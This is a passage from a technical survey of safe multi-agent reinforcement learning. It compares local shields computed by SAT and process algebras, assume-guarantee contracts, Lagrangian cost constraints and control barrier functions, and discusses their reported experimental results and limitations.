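| (a0, a0) | (a0, a1) | {a0} ∩ {a1} = ∅ | Fails |
| (a0, a0) | (a1, a0) | {a0} | Works |
| (a1, a1) | (a0, a1) | {a1} | Works |
| (a1, a1) | (a1, a0) | {a1} ∩ {a0} = ∅ | Fails |

In the choices that work, agent 2 always takes the same action, and agent 1, which can tell the two states apart, adapts to it. If agent 1 couldn't tell them apart either, all four choices would fail, because no single joint action is safe in both states.

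The paper's simpler "naive" algorithm arbitrarily picks a product set for each state and reports failure if any intersection is empty. It would succeed half the time in this example, but only about once in a million attempts if a model contained 20 independent copies of the problem. Trying every combination is also impractical because their number grows exponentially with the number of states.

### Encoding the choice as a satisfiability problem

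Melcer and colleagues instead turn the choice into a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problem. A SAT solver takes true-or-false variables and logical conditions on them, and either finds values that meet all the conditions or proves that none exist. SAT is NP-complete, but modern solvers can handle many very large instances.

The encoding has one variable for each state and possible product set, which is true if the method chooses that set. Another variable for each agent, observation and action is true if the local shield permits the action. The conditions are as follows:

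- Every state has a chosen product set.
- If a chosen set excludes an action for agent i, agent i's shield forbids that action after every observation it might receive in that state.
- Every agent has at least one permitted action after every observation.

In the two-agent example, choosing (a0, a0) for s0 forbids agent 2 from taking a1, and choosing (a0, a1) for s1 forbids it from taking a0. The last condition requires agent 2 to be allowed a0 or a1, so the solver can't make both choices.

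These local shields depend only on the current observation. To add memory, the method replaces each observation with the latest H + 1 observations. For robots with momentum, H = 1 can be enough, because two successive positions reveal the velocity.

For any fixed H there are finitely many observation sequences, so the search always ends. A negative answer applies only to that memory length and that central shield. With a longer memory, the robots might be able to tell the states apart. They might also be able to avoid the confusing states, but the method misses such solutions because it requires a safe local action in every state the central shield lets the team reach. Since the general problem is undecidable, no algorithm can determine in every case whether further searching would help.

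More memory also makes the SAT problem much larger. The table gives the problem's size and the time needed to split the central shield for two robots in the paper's hardest task.

| Grid | Steps of memory | Variables | Time on a laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 0 | 15,106 | Under 0.1 s |
| 6 × 6 | 1 | 602,990 | 3 s |
| 6 × 6 | 2 | 25,841,806 | 273 s |
| 10 × 10 | 0 | 127,296 | 0.6 s |
| 10 × 10 | 1 | 5,763,840 | 53 s |

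### Results with limited sight

Melcer and colleagues compared the method with their 2022 algorithm, the naive algorithm, a central shield and no shield. Each test had two agents with random starting positions. The table gives average discounted rewards, with violations per 100 test episodes in brackets. Shielded agents had no violations.

| Task | 2022 method | Naive | SAT | Central shield | No shield |
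|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, full view | 29.4 | 29.5 | 30.1 | 31.1 | 28.1 (0.9) |
| Momentum, positions and velocities visible | 51.3 | 53.0 | 50.0 | 51.7 | 48.7 (0.1) |
| Momentum, only positions visible | 26.0 | 28.8 | 27.6 | 29.7 | 17.0 (69.2) |
| Grid world, view of two cells | Fails | 61.1 | 45.0 | 61.8 | 5.6 (113.4) |
| Flashlight | Fails | Fails | Next table | Next table | Next table |

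The naive algorithm succeeds in the grid world with a view of two cells because robots that can't see each other are too far apart to collide in one step. Every move is then safe, so the intersections can't be empty. Melcer and colleagues see no reason for the SAT shield to do worse than the naive one there and attribute such differences to chance. That row also comes from only one of four maps. On the other three, every kind of agent had a negative average reward, even with a central shield, so those maps provide little evidence about local shields.

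Flashlight is a harder test. Two robots on an open grid can see only adjacent cells and must move at every step. Each can switch on a light that, for one step, reveals the other robot if it is within five cells. The light then takes several steps to recharge.

Robots can avoid collisions here without seeing each other. For example, both could follow the same one-way circuit through every cell, since robots in different cells would always move to different cells. But such a rule leaves them little freedom to head for their goals. With memory, a robot that has just seen the other can rule out a collision for a short time after the light goes off, so its shield can permit more moves.

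| Grid | Recharge time | SAT, no memory | SAT, one step | SAT, two steps | Central shield | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 3 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 84.7 | 83.4 (7.2) |
| 6 × 6 | 4 | 53.1 | 68.5 | 72.0 | 83.7 | 82.7 (5.1) |
| 6 × 6 | 5 | −20.6 | 56.0 | 67.1 | 81.6 | 83.5 (5.2) |
| 6 × 6 | 6 | −23.8 | 30.0 | 62.9 | 76.9 | 83.5 (5.5) |
| 10 × 10 | 2 | −52.4 | 57.2 | Not tested | 16.9 | 43.2 (6.9) |
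| 10 × 10 | 3 | −109.6 | 38.1 | Not tested | 14.5 | 18.3 (9.3) |
| 10 × 10 | 4 | −171.7 | −55.1 | Not tested | 38.9 | 49.8 (6.4) |

On the larger grid with a recharge time of 3, one step of memory raises the average reward from −109.6 to 38.1. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024), a shorter version of the work, reports −51.3 and 52.4 for the same setting. So the exact scores are not very stable, but both versions show a large improvement.

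The improvement has limits. With a recharge time of 4, robots with one step of memory still scored −55.1 on the larger grid. The full paper reports this result in its appendix, not in its main table. Two steps of memory might have helped, as they did on the smaller grid, but would have made the SAT problem much larger.

On the smaller grid, robots with two steps of memory scored about 10 to 15 points less than robots with a central shield, which is a reasonable estimate of how much the local shields lowered scores there. On the larger grid, the local shields did better than the central one at recharge times of 2 and 3. Melcer and colleagues suggest that a central shield can make learning harder, because it blocks an action at some times and permits it at others for reasons the robot can't observe. The evidence for this is weak, because the central shield's results varied widely over the ten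 runs and it was far ahead at a recharge time of 4.

### Shields written as processes

In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) let engineers specify how the safe states should change over time, using a small formal language called a shield process algebra. The term Sh.P means that the next state must belong to the set Sh, after which the process continues as P. A guarded choice P₁ ‖_g P₂ continues as P₁ if the current state is in the set g, and as P₂ otherwise. The term μX.P repeats a process, while "idle" ends one in success and "fail" ends one in failure.

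Their "blind agents" example has two agents that observe nothing useful, so each receives the same observation at every step. Its process is

(Sh₁.Sh₂.Sh₃.idle) ‖_g fail,

where g contains the known starting layout and the three sets describe a safe route to the targets. As a concrete version, suppose robot 2 stands directly between robot 1 and robot 1's target below. Robot 2's own target is the cell to its right.

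| Step | Required next state | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot 2 is on its target, and robot 1 has not moved | Wait | Right |
| 2 | Robot 1 is in the middle cell | Down | Wait |
| 3 | Both robots are on their targets | Down | Wait |

Software turns the process into a global Mealy machine, a finite automaton that gives an output for each input. Here the input is the global state and the output is a product set of safe actions. The software then builds a local machine for each robot. Each local machine reads only its own robot's observations, tracks all the states the global machine might be in, and permits only actions that are safe in all of them.

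The blind robots' observations don't help them, but the process has only one possible sequence, so each local machine can follow it by counting steps. For Yang and Yoshida's example, the model checker PRISM calculated a probability of zero for both a collision and running out of permitted actions, whatever policies the agents followed.

This works only if the robots know the starting layout and start together. In the version above, robot 1 would drive into robot 2 if robot 2 started two steps late.

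A shield based only on current observations could make both blind agents wait forever, so Yang and Yoshida's statement that no such shield can exist for them is too strong. However, because such a shield has no memory, it can't make an agent wait first and move later when the agent's observation never changes.

### When a local shield has no action to offer

Yang and Yoshida also tested two general shields on small grids with many obstacles. The process P₁ requires every next state to be safe, which often forces agents to stay where they are. P₂ has a separate branch for each possible joint observation, so it permits more movement. Agents chose at random from their permitted actions. The table gives the proportion of runs with each outcome.

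| Grid and agents | View radius | Collisions without a shield | All reach targets: no shield | All reach targets: P₁ | All reach targets: P₂ | P₂ offers no action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4, 2 agents | 2 | 0.727 | 0.273 | 0.051 | 0.929 | 0 |
| 4 × 4, 2 agents | 1 | 0.727 | 0.273 | 0.055 | 0.906 | 0 |
| 4 × 4, 2 agents | 0 | 0.727 | 0.273 | 0.046 | 0.295 | 0.325 |
| 3 × 3, 3 agents | 1 | 0.986 | 0.015 | 0.017 | 0.292 | 0.363 |
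| 4 × 4, 3 agents | 1 | 0.969 | 0.031 | 0.006 | 0.256 | 0.414 |
| 4 × 4, 3 agents | 2 | 0.969 | 0.031 | 0.009 | 0.533 | 0.022 |

Neither shield allowed a collision, and P₁ always permitted at least one action. But with three agents on the 4 × 4 grid and a radius of 1, P₂ ran out of permitted actions in 41.4% of runs. Increasing the radius to 2 reduced this to 2.2%.

Robots can therefore have zero collisions even if they sometimes have no safe way to continue. A real robot needs a fallback when its shield permits no action, and stopping may be unsafe if another robot is about to enter its cell. The 2024 SAT method prevents this by failing before deployment if it can't give every agent a permitted action after every observation. Yang and Yoshida's method can produce a shield in more cases, but engineers must then check how likely the shield is to run out of actions. PRISM can calculate this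 probability.

Some of P₂'s failures may be avoidable. The global machine always picks the largest available product set in a fixed way, without checking whether the choices for different states fit together. In the example with s0 and s1, such a choice could leave agent 2 with nothing to do. Yang and Yoshida suggest using the SAT method here in future.

The researchers also trained agents by Q-learning on a 3 × 3 grid with two agents and a radius of 1. All the shielded agents avoided collisions, and P₂ always left at least one action available. Agents reached their targets most often with P₂, whether it was used during training or added afterwards.

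### Correct models and small abstractions

All these guarantees depend on the model used to compute the shield. Such a model is difficult to write, even for experts. Melcer and colleagues report in their 2022 paper that they wrote several versions of their models, each with "subtle but serious bugs", before they had accurate ones.

The model can be much simpler than the real environment. In 2024, Melcer and colleagues gave conditions that keep the simplification safe. The model must cover every observation that each agent might receive. As with single-agent shields, it must also include every event that can happen, but it may include events that never do. For example, instead of tracking the battery, the Flashlight model assumes that any attempt to switch on the light might fail.

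Leaving out details also makes the model smaller. Two robots on a 10 by 10 grid have 9,900 possible pairs of positions but only 360 relative positions, which may be enough for a rule about collisions. An engineer could also merge all states in which the robots are at least ten cells apart. The model would then have to allow a step from this merged state to a distance of eight or nine cells, because both robots can move towards each other.

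Merging too many states can make it impossible to find a shield. If a single state covered every distance of two cells or more, two robots in that state might collide in one step. The shield would then have to restrict robots on opposite sides of the warehouse as if they were only two cells apart.

Even simplified models can be large. The 2022 shield for two robots in a grid world had 71,130 states before the researchers removed duplicates and unreachable states. For continuous positions, an engineer must also choose how finely to divide the space. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Uppaal Coshy*, note that finer grids give more precise shields but take more memory. Their tool compresses the finished shield into a decision tree.

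Other researchers are trying to make models easier to obtain or less likely to be wrong. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the safety model automatically for its own grid environments. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the model during training and updates the shield as the estimates improve, which gives a probabilistic guarantee. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repairs the specification when a shield's assumptions about the environment turn out to be false. This work doesn't solve the problem of dividing a shield among agents with different observations.

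Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2025), in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train local shields without a model of the environment. A neural network scores each agent's actions between 0 and 1, and the shield permits those that score above 0.5. The network also predicts whether the joint action is safe, and by design this prediction can't be lower than the lowest individual score. If the network correctly predicts a value near 0 for an unsafe joint action, at least one agent's score must also be near 0, and that agent's shield blocks its action. Each agent's highest score is always 1, so its shield always permits at least one action.

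In tests on a grid world and the cooking game Overcooked, unsafe actions fell to zero as the shields learned. However, the agents had to collide during training to learn what was unsafe, and the method doesn't guarantee that the learned shield is correct. It also assumes that every agent observes the global state and that every state has a safe joint action, which rules out robots that can't stop in time.

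## Contracts that let agents rely on one another's safe behaviour

Local shields often forbid safe actions because an agent can't be sure what its teammates will do. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli illustrate this in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* with two agents that each choose 0 or 1. Only the joint choice (1, 1) is unsafe, and the team does best with (1, 0). If each agent must be safe whatever the other does, neither may choose 1, which leaves only (0, 0). But if agent 2 commits to always choosing 0, agent 1 can safely choose 1, and the team gets its best outcome.

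A contract is a set of such promises, one per agent, that together imply the team's safety requirement. Contracts still have the limits of local shields, because the permitted actions, {0, 1} for agent 1 and {0} for agent 2, form a product set that excludes the safe choice (0, 1). The shield decomposition methods in the previous section can find the same set, but they choose which agent to restrict without considering reward. With contracts, a learning algorithm can compare these options by reward.

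### When agents can rely on promises

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a way to verify a system one component at a time. The notation ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩ means that component C guarantees G as long as A holds. If agent 2 guarantees G without any assumption, and agent 1 guarantees safety assuming G, then the two together are safe.

When agents' promises depend on each other, every agent can keep its promise without behaving as intended. Suppose two agents each promise to choose 0 if the other does. If both choose 1, neither has broken its promise. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about traffic lights: if every junction promises to prevent congestion as long as its neighbours do, the whole network can be congested without any junction having broken its promise.

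*Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) mentions two remedies from earlier work. One puts the components in a fixed order so that their promises can't depend on one another in a circle. The other uses induction over time, as Misra and Chandy did in 1981.

For example, suppose two robots drive side by side in marked lanes, and a robot that gets bumped slides out of its lane. Each can guarantee that it will stay in its lane only if the other doesn't bump it, so each guarantee depends on the other. But both robots start in their lanes, and if both are in their lanes at one step, neither can bump the other before the next. By induction, they stay in their lanes forever.

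### An ordered chain of promises

In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) put the agents in a fixed order, and each agent may rely only on the promises of agents before it. In their main example, a line of cars, each controlled car must keep the gap to the car ahead between 0 and 200 metres, and it observes only that gap and the two cars' speeds.

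A car with another behind it can't guarantee this alone, because if the car behind hits it, both come to a standstill and it can no longer control the gap ahead. The last car has no car behind it, so it can guarantee unconditionally that it won't hit the car in front. The car in front relies on that guarantee to make the same one to the car ahead of it, and so on up the line.

To compute a car's shield, the method removes behaviour that the earlier promises rule out and keeps only the variables the car observes. It counts an observation as safe only if every global state that fits it is safe. The shield therefore runs on local observations. Brorholt and colleagues prove that the shields together keep the whole line safe, provided each one exists.

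With three cars and a maximum gap of 200 metres, the computation of a central shield was less than 3% complete after 12 hours, while a local shield took 6.5 seconds. The researchers could reuse that local shield for all nine controlled cars in a longer line. When they reduced the maximum gap to 50 metres, a central shield took 78 minutes and the local shields took 3 seconds.

The other example is a chemical plant with ten tanks, where each agent observes only its own tank's level and a shared clock. No tank may overflow, and the two that supply consumers must never run dry. One of these two can't meet peak demand from its outside supplier alone, so it also needs material from other tanks. Its agent can't see those tanks' levels, but it doesn't need to if their agents promise never to let them run dry.

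Ordering the agents can also simplify training. In "cascading learning", each agent trains after the agents whose behaviour affects it, so its surroundings don't change later. In the plant, cascading learning reached a cost of 172, compared with 292 for a shielded central learner and 291 for MAPPO without shields. In the line of cars, it reached 26,435, compared with 16,854 for the best MAPPO run, but the MAPPO cars drove so close together that they risked crashing.

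The main limits are that an engineer has to write the promises by hand and that some teams, such as the robots in adjacent lanes, have no suitable order.

### Certifying all the promises together

Adalat and colleagues allow agents to rely on one another in a circle, because they check the whole contract at once. Their method uses a finite model of the environment and works as follows:

1. An engineer writes the team's safety rule in temporal logic. Software then lists candidate promises for each agent, which are short formulas such as "always stay on the plate".
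2. The software combines these into contracts and discards any contract whose promises don't imply the team's rule.
3. It turns each promise into an automaton that follows events and enters a bad state once the agent has irreversibly broken the promise.
4. It builds a model whose states combine the environment's state with the states of all the automata.
5. It works backwards from the combined states in which an automaton is in a bad state, as in the computation of a central shield. But it keeps a state only if some non-empty product set of actions leads only to states that it also keeps. The result is called a fixed point, and the contract is certified if the starting state remains.
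6. For each remaining state, it picks one safe product set, preferring those with the most actions. Agent i's part of the set is its mask, the list of actions it may take.

The circular promises are sound because the masks enforce all of them from the first step. Every permitted joint action leads to one of the remaining states, so no agent can be the first to break its promise.

In the example with two agents, one contract has agent 2 always choose 0, which gives agent 1 the mask {0, 1} and agent 2 the mask {0}. Another has agent 1 always choose 0, which swaps the masks. Both are safe, but the team should use the first if (1, 0) is worth 10 and (0, 1) is worth 6.

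A bandit algorithm, which balances trying options against using the best one so far, makes this choice during training. It uses one contract for a block of five or ten episodes and records the team's average return. After trying every contract once, it picks the one with the highest score:

μ_C + β √(log(1 + N) / N_C).

Here μ_C is contract C's average return, N_C is the number of blocks that have used it, and N is the total over all contracts. Older blocks count for less, by a factor of 0.95 per block. With β = 1 and steady returns of 10 and 6, the bandit would use the better contract for about 38 blocks before trying the other one again. Such retries are useful because a contract's return can change as the agents learn.

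The team changes contracts only between episodes, so a poor choice can reduce reward but can't make the team unsafe. The team can use the best safe policy only if some certified contract permits it, and even then there is no proof that the bandit will settle on that contract.

### Tests in six environments

Adalat and colleagues compared 15 algorithms in six environments, each with two or three learning agents. They trained each applicable algorithm three times per environment, for a million steps each time. Two of the algorithms used contracts, five used other shields and eight had no shield. The last column counts the retained contracts that require more than the safety rule itself.

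| Environment | Safety rule | Contracts considered | Certified | Stricter than the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | Keep a safe gap | 12,001 | 22 | 1 |
| Connector | Keep reserved routes clear | 4,097 | 81 | 1 |
| Flatland | No train gets stuck in a deadlock | 4,097 | 337 | 2 |
| Level-Based Foraging | No failed attempt to lift food | 4,097 | 390 | 1 |
| Pressure Plate | The runner always has a way back | 2 | 1 | 1 |
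| RWARE (warehouse) | Empty robots give way to loaded ones | 1,369 | 16 | 0 |

In Car Platoon, Flatland and Level-Based Foraging, agents with contracts earned higher rewards than agents with ordinary local shields, and nearly as high as those of a shielded central controller. In the other three environments, no ordinary local shield exists for the safety rule. In the warehouse, for example, an empty robot must not stay in front of a robot carrying a requested shelf. Whether the empty robot can get out of the way depends on what the loaded robot does in the same step, so the empty robot has no action that is safe for every choice the loaded robot could make.

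Ordinary local shields are a weak comparison, though, because shield decomposition already lets one agent give way to another. These tests don't show how much contracts improve on shield decomposition.

The comparison in Pressure Plate is weaker still. Two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, crosses to a goal. Under the contract, the holders promise not to leave their plates until the runner reaches the goal. The comparison shield kept the runner out of every doorway, so the runner could never cross. The contract doesn't need circular reasoning, because the holders can keep their promises whatever the runner does. Only one contract was certified, so the bandit had no alternatives to choose from.

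Larger masks aren't always better. In Level-Based Foraging, two agents have to lift a piece of food together. When both stand next to it, a safe product set must either make both lift or let neither lift. The second option leaves each agent more actions, so preferring large sets would mean choosing it, and the team would never collect the food. This may be why the researchers found safe contracts with poor rewards there.

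Training runs with contract-based PPO took between 0.73 and 1.04 hours, about the same as with ordinary shields. These times exclude finding and certifying the contracts.

### Promises that hold with some probability

In Kazemi and colleagues' method, each agent trains against an imagined opponent that controls its neighbours and can make them do anything consistent with their contracts. This training gives a minimum probability that the agent achieves its objective. For two agents, the researchers prove that the product of these minimums is a lower bound on the probability that both succeed, and they state that the proof extends to larger networks.

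The method was tested on nine junctions, where no traffic light should have more than 20 cars waiting at any time in 100 steps. The junctions are alike, so one 100-minute training run was enough for all of them. The product bound weakens as agents are added. For nine junctions, it would be 0.91 if each had a minimum of 0.99, but only 0.39 if each had a minimum of 0.9.

*Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Low and colleagues, 2024) bounds the chance that any agent fails by adding up the agents' individual failure probabilities. If two agents each meet their own requirement with probability at least 0.9, both do so with probability at least 0.8. Each agent assumes the other will meet its requirement and plans for the worst behaviour that this allows.

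Computing separate plans took 2.2 seconds on a 4 by 4 grid, compared with 111 seconds for a central plan. On an 8 by 8 grid, it took 57 seconds instead of 9.5 hours. The separate plans earned about 98% of the central plan's reward on both grids.

However, the agents in this model can't affect each other's movements, and each requirement concerns only one agent's route. Safety therefore doesn't depend on the assumption about the other agent, which only makes the reward estimate less pessimistic. The method also can't express the rule that two robots must not collide.

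*Distributed Policy Synthesis of Multi-Agent Systems with Graph Temporal Logic Specifications* (Cubuktepe, Xu and Topcu, 2020) allows requirements that involve an agent's neighbours. Agents are the nodes of a graph, and edges connect those that share a task. A formula in graph temporal logic might require a police officer or one of their neighbours to be at a certain junction in every three time steps. The method splits the planning problem into one linear program per agent and adjusts the solutions until neighbours' plans agree. Its running time grows linearly with the number of agents but exponentially with the number of neighbours, and it can handle hundreds of agents.

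Stricter requirements reduce reward. In a test with 100 crop fields, half of which had a disease-control requirement, raising the required probability from 0.6 to 0.9 cut the average yield from 5.05 to 3.61 when infected fields recovered slowly, but only from 9.00 to 8.60 when they recovered quickly.

The faster version of the method gives each agent a policy that depends only on its own state, but its guarantee appears to have a gap. The constraints make neighbours' plans agree on how often each combination of states occurs, but they don't require the agents' positions to be independent. For example, a plan could place each of two officers at junction A half the time, with the other always at junction B at those moments. If the officers choose separately, they cover both junctions only half the time. The same failure occurs when students copy a central policy that does not factor.

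In newer work, contracts can also commit an agent to completing a task. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) divides a team's task into events, each with a time limit and a required probability of success. An algorithm assigns the events to agents, trains the agents, and reassigns events when an agent does badly.

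In one test, a knight, a king and a rook must press plates to open gates so that the king can reach a throne. After 940,000 training steps, the king still pressed the first plate in only 1% of attempts, so the algorithm switched to another route. By 2.75 million steps, the six events on the final route had success rates of 98% to 100%, which multiply to about 96%. These rates are estimates from trials, not proven minimums. On three other tasks, all five training runs reached a 100% success rate by the end, and the comparison methods needed 7 to 11 times as much training time.

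### What each agent must know about the others

The methods differ in what an agent needs to know when it acts.

| Method | What the agent needs to know | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Brorholt and colleagues | Its own current observation | The promises must have an order |
| Adalat and colleagues | Enough to work out its mask, which may depend on the full state | The model covers the whole team |
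| Kazemi and colleagues | Its own state and a summary of each neighbour's, such as whether a queue is short, medium or long | The safety bound weakens as agents are added |
| Kalagarla and colleagues | Its own state | Agents can't affect each other's movements |
| Cubuktepe and colleagues, faster version | Its own state | Agents can't affect each other's movements |
| Klukas and Neary | Its own state, the state of shared objects such as gates, and reports of relevant events | Only one event is in progress at a time, and idle agents must not interfere |

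Contracts fix a coordination failure in which an agent avoids a safe action because its teammates might make it unsafe, but they don't generally give the agent information it can't observe. Adalat and colleagues define each agent's policy as a function of the full state, and each mask as a function of the full state and all the automata, so partial observability remains a problem.

The paper states that, to run the masks on separate agents, each agent must be able to work out its mask from its own observation history and the name of the current contract. The agents then don't need to communicate during an episode. But certification doesn't check this condition, so a contract can be certified even if an agent can't tell which actions its mask allows. The safety proof assumes that every agent applies the correct mask. In the tests, agents could sense three cells away in Pressure Plate and one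 cell away in the warehouse, but the paper doesn't report whether this was enough.

In Level-Based Foraging, an agent may lift only when its teammate is also next to the food and must lift in the same step. The agents could check this condition because they saw the whole 5 by 5 field. If they saw less far, an agent might not know whether its teammate was there and could be left with no permitted action, as happened with some of Yang and Yoshida's local shields.

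The wording of a promise matters when robots have limited sight. A robot that knows only its own position can keep the promise "I will never enter the crossing". To keep the promise "I will stay out of the crossing while robot 1 is approaching", it also has to know where robot 1 is, and at a blind corner it doesn't. The first promise is easier to keep, but it stops the robot from using the crossing even when no other robot is coming.

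## Cost budgets and barrier functions for local policies

Most of the shields and contracts described so far require an algorithm to work through the states of a finite model. Two other families of methods avoid this. One penalises unsafe behaviour during training, and the other calculates a safety margin from a formula while the robots run.

### Putting a price on a safety cost

Suppose a policy π has expected total reward J(π) and expected total safety cost C(π), and the designer wants the highest reward with C(π) ≤ d. Lagrangian methods replace the limit with a price λ ≥ 0, called a multiplier:

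L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d).

For a fixed λ, maximising this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm compares the average measured cost Ĉ with the limit and updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d)),

where η is a step size. The price rises while the team is over the limit and falls while it is under. Kushwaha and colleagues point out that a high final price means the agents are giving up a lot of reward to reduce the cost.

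For example, suppose a shortcut earns a robot 1 extra point per shift but causes 0.3 shelf scrapes on average. The limit is 0.1 scrapes per shift, λ starts at 0 and η is 1. The shortcut is worth taking while 1 − 0.3λ is positive, which means until λ reaches about 3.33. The robot takes it in each of the first 17 rounds of training, raising λ by 0.2 each time. When λ reaches 3.4, the robot stops, and λ falls by 0.1 in each round without the shortcut. From then on, the robot takes the shortcut in one round out of three.

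The robot averages exactly 0.1 scrapes in the long run, but it exceeded the limit in all of the first 17 rounds and still exceeds it in every third round. A policy that took the shortcut at random on a third of shifts would meet the limit consistently, though single shifts could still contain several scrapes. With neural networks, there is no general guarantee that the penalty and the policy will converge.

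The penalty weight and the measured cost, like the team reward, are needed only during training, so this method works with policies that use only local histories.

### MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) introduced MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian (MAPPO-L), which later served as baselines for SafeDiSTL. MAPPO-L uses the multiplier update above. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it needs less computation than MACPO but doesn't guarantee that hard constraints are met.

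MACPO updates the agents one at a time and restricts each update so that the costs should stay within their limits. It relies on the bound

C(new) ≤ C(old) + estimated change + ν Σ_i D_i,

where D_i is the largest change in agent i's policy in any state, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The factor ν equals 4γM/(1 − γ)², where M is the most by which one action can change the expected cost. Gu and colleagues prove that, if the updates are small enough, the reward never falls and every policy along the way meets the limits on expected cost. The team must therefore start with a policy that already meets them.

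This bound allows only tiny updates. With γ = 0.99 and M = 1, ν is 39,600. If the cost is 0.1 below its limit and the estimated change is zero, the policy changes can total at most 0.1/39,600, or about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. That lets one agent raise an action's probability from 0.5 to about 0.501. The practical algorithm uses approximations and sample estimates instead, and Zheng and colleagues note that it doesn't guarantee every run meets the constraint.

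The theorem also assumes that every agent's policy takes the global state as input. *HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni et al., 2025) argues that this makes decentralised execution infeasible when agents have only partial views. That claim is too strong, because engineers can apply the same updates to policies that take local observations as input, although the theorem as stated no longer applies to them.

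### Five agents with budgets for each episode

In *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, Silva (2026) trains local policies for five agents that defend a simulated computer network. The model is a constrained Dec-POMDP, which limits expected costs. Four agents each monitor one part of the network, and the fifth monitors three. All five see alerts from their own parts and short messages from teammates, while a central critic uses all the observations during training.

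Restore, one possible response to an intrusion, reinstalls a machine but takes it offline. In each episode of 500 steps, the team may use Restore at most 50 times, change the firewall at most 20 times, and use Restore without a visible alert at most 10 times. Each budget has its own multiplier. MAPPO trained only on reward used Restore about 355 times per episode. At that level, one update with Silva's step size of 0.01 would raise the multiplier for total Restore use by 0.01 × (355 − 50), or about 3.

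Silva compared constrained MAPPO with a method that also tracks the remaining budgets, gives extra weight to the worst episodes and predicts how an intrusion will spread. The table covers 600 episodes from three training runs for each of the three learned policies.

| Policy | Average score (higher is better) | Average number of Restores | Episodes over the Restore budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, reward only | −3,979 | 355.4 | 100% |
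| Constrained MAPPO | −6,992 | 15.5 | 0.3% |
| Fuller method | −8,144 | 48.2 | 13.8% |
| Random actions | −5,149 | 426.1 | 100% |
| Doing nothing | −6,792 | 0 | 0% |

The fuller method's average of 48.2 Restores is within the budget of 50, but about one episode in seven exceeds it.

Constrained MAPPO exceeded the budget in only two episodes, but it used both the multiplier and a fallback rule that blocked an action once its budget had run out, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The fallback needs the team's running total, which an agent can't work out from its own observations. Even with the fallback, the team can go over budget if several agents use Restore in the same step when only one use remains.

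A bigger problem is that constrained MAPPO scored slightly worse than doing nothing, which also never exceeds a budget. Silva is right that a policy that exceeds its budget in every episode isn't fit for use under these rules, but the results for the constrained policies don't yet show that a team can defend the network well while staying within budget.

In a smaller test of 100 episodes, Silva added a filter that predicts whether an action will lead to a budget violation within 100 steps. With the filter, the fuller method exceeded the Restore budget in 5% of episodes and the firewall budget in 31%.

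### A safety margin that can't shrink too fast

A control barrier function h(s) measures how far a state is from danger. It is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. An action is allowed only if

h(s_{t+1}) − h(s_t) ≥ −αh(s_t),

for a chosen α between 0 and 1. Rearranging gives h(s_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − α)h(s_t), so each step must keep at least a fraction 1 − α of the margin. After t steps, h(s_t) ≥ (1 − α)^t h(s_0). If the robots start in a safe state, the margin therefore never becomes negative. In continuous time, the condition is dh/dt ≥ −αh, and the margin can shrink no faster than h(0)e^{−αt}.

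Suppose two robots face each other on a line, 5 metres apart, and must stay at least 1 metre apart. The barrier function is h = x₂ − x₁ − 1, which is 4 at the start. If α = 0.5, they may close the gap by at most 0.5 × 4 = 2 metres in the first step. If they move the full 2 metres closer, the margin falls to 2 metres, so they may close the gap by at most 1 metre in the next step, then 0.5 metres, and so on.

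The robots can enforce this separately by splitting the allowance equally. Each may advance by at most αh/2, which is 1 metre in the first step. A robot only has to measure the gap, and it doesn't need to know what the other will do. It can always comply by standing still. But when one robot is parked, its half of the allowance goes unused, because the other is still limited to its own half.

With several neighbours, each one adds its own condition. If the robot's motion follows ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)a, then

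dh/dt = ∇h(s) · f(s) + ∇h(s) · g(s)a,

so every condition is linear in the action a. A filter can then choose the allowed action closest to the one the policy wanted by solving a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Like a shield, the filter corrects actions while the robot runs, but it doesn't need a table of states.

### What the robots must know for the guarantee to hold

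Real robots can't stop instantly, so the margin must include their braking distance. Suppose both robots drive towards each other at 2 metres per second and can each brake at 1 metre per second squared. The gap between them closes at 4 metres per second, and if both brake, that speed falls by 2 metres per second every second. They need 4²/(2 × 2) = 4 metres to stop, plus the 1 metre they must keep between them.

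Each robot must therefore sense the other from at least 5 metres away. It can ignore robots beyond that distance, so local observations can be enough. If the sensors reach only 3 metres, the robots have 2 metres to stop in, and each must limit its speed to about 1.4 metres per second. The sensing range may be much shorter at a blind corner, so a robot has to slow down before it gets there.

The robots' dynamics must also be known. If a slippery floor halves their braking power, they need 8 metres to stop instead of 4, so starting to brake at 5 metres is too late. It is also too late if one robot brakes but its neighbour doesn't follow the rule and keeps driving.

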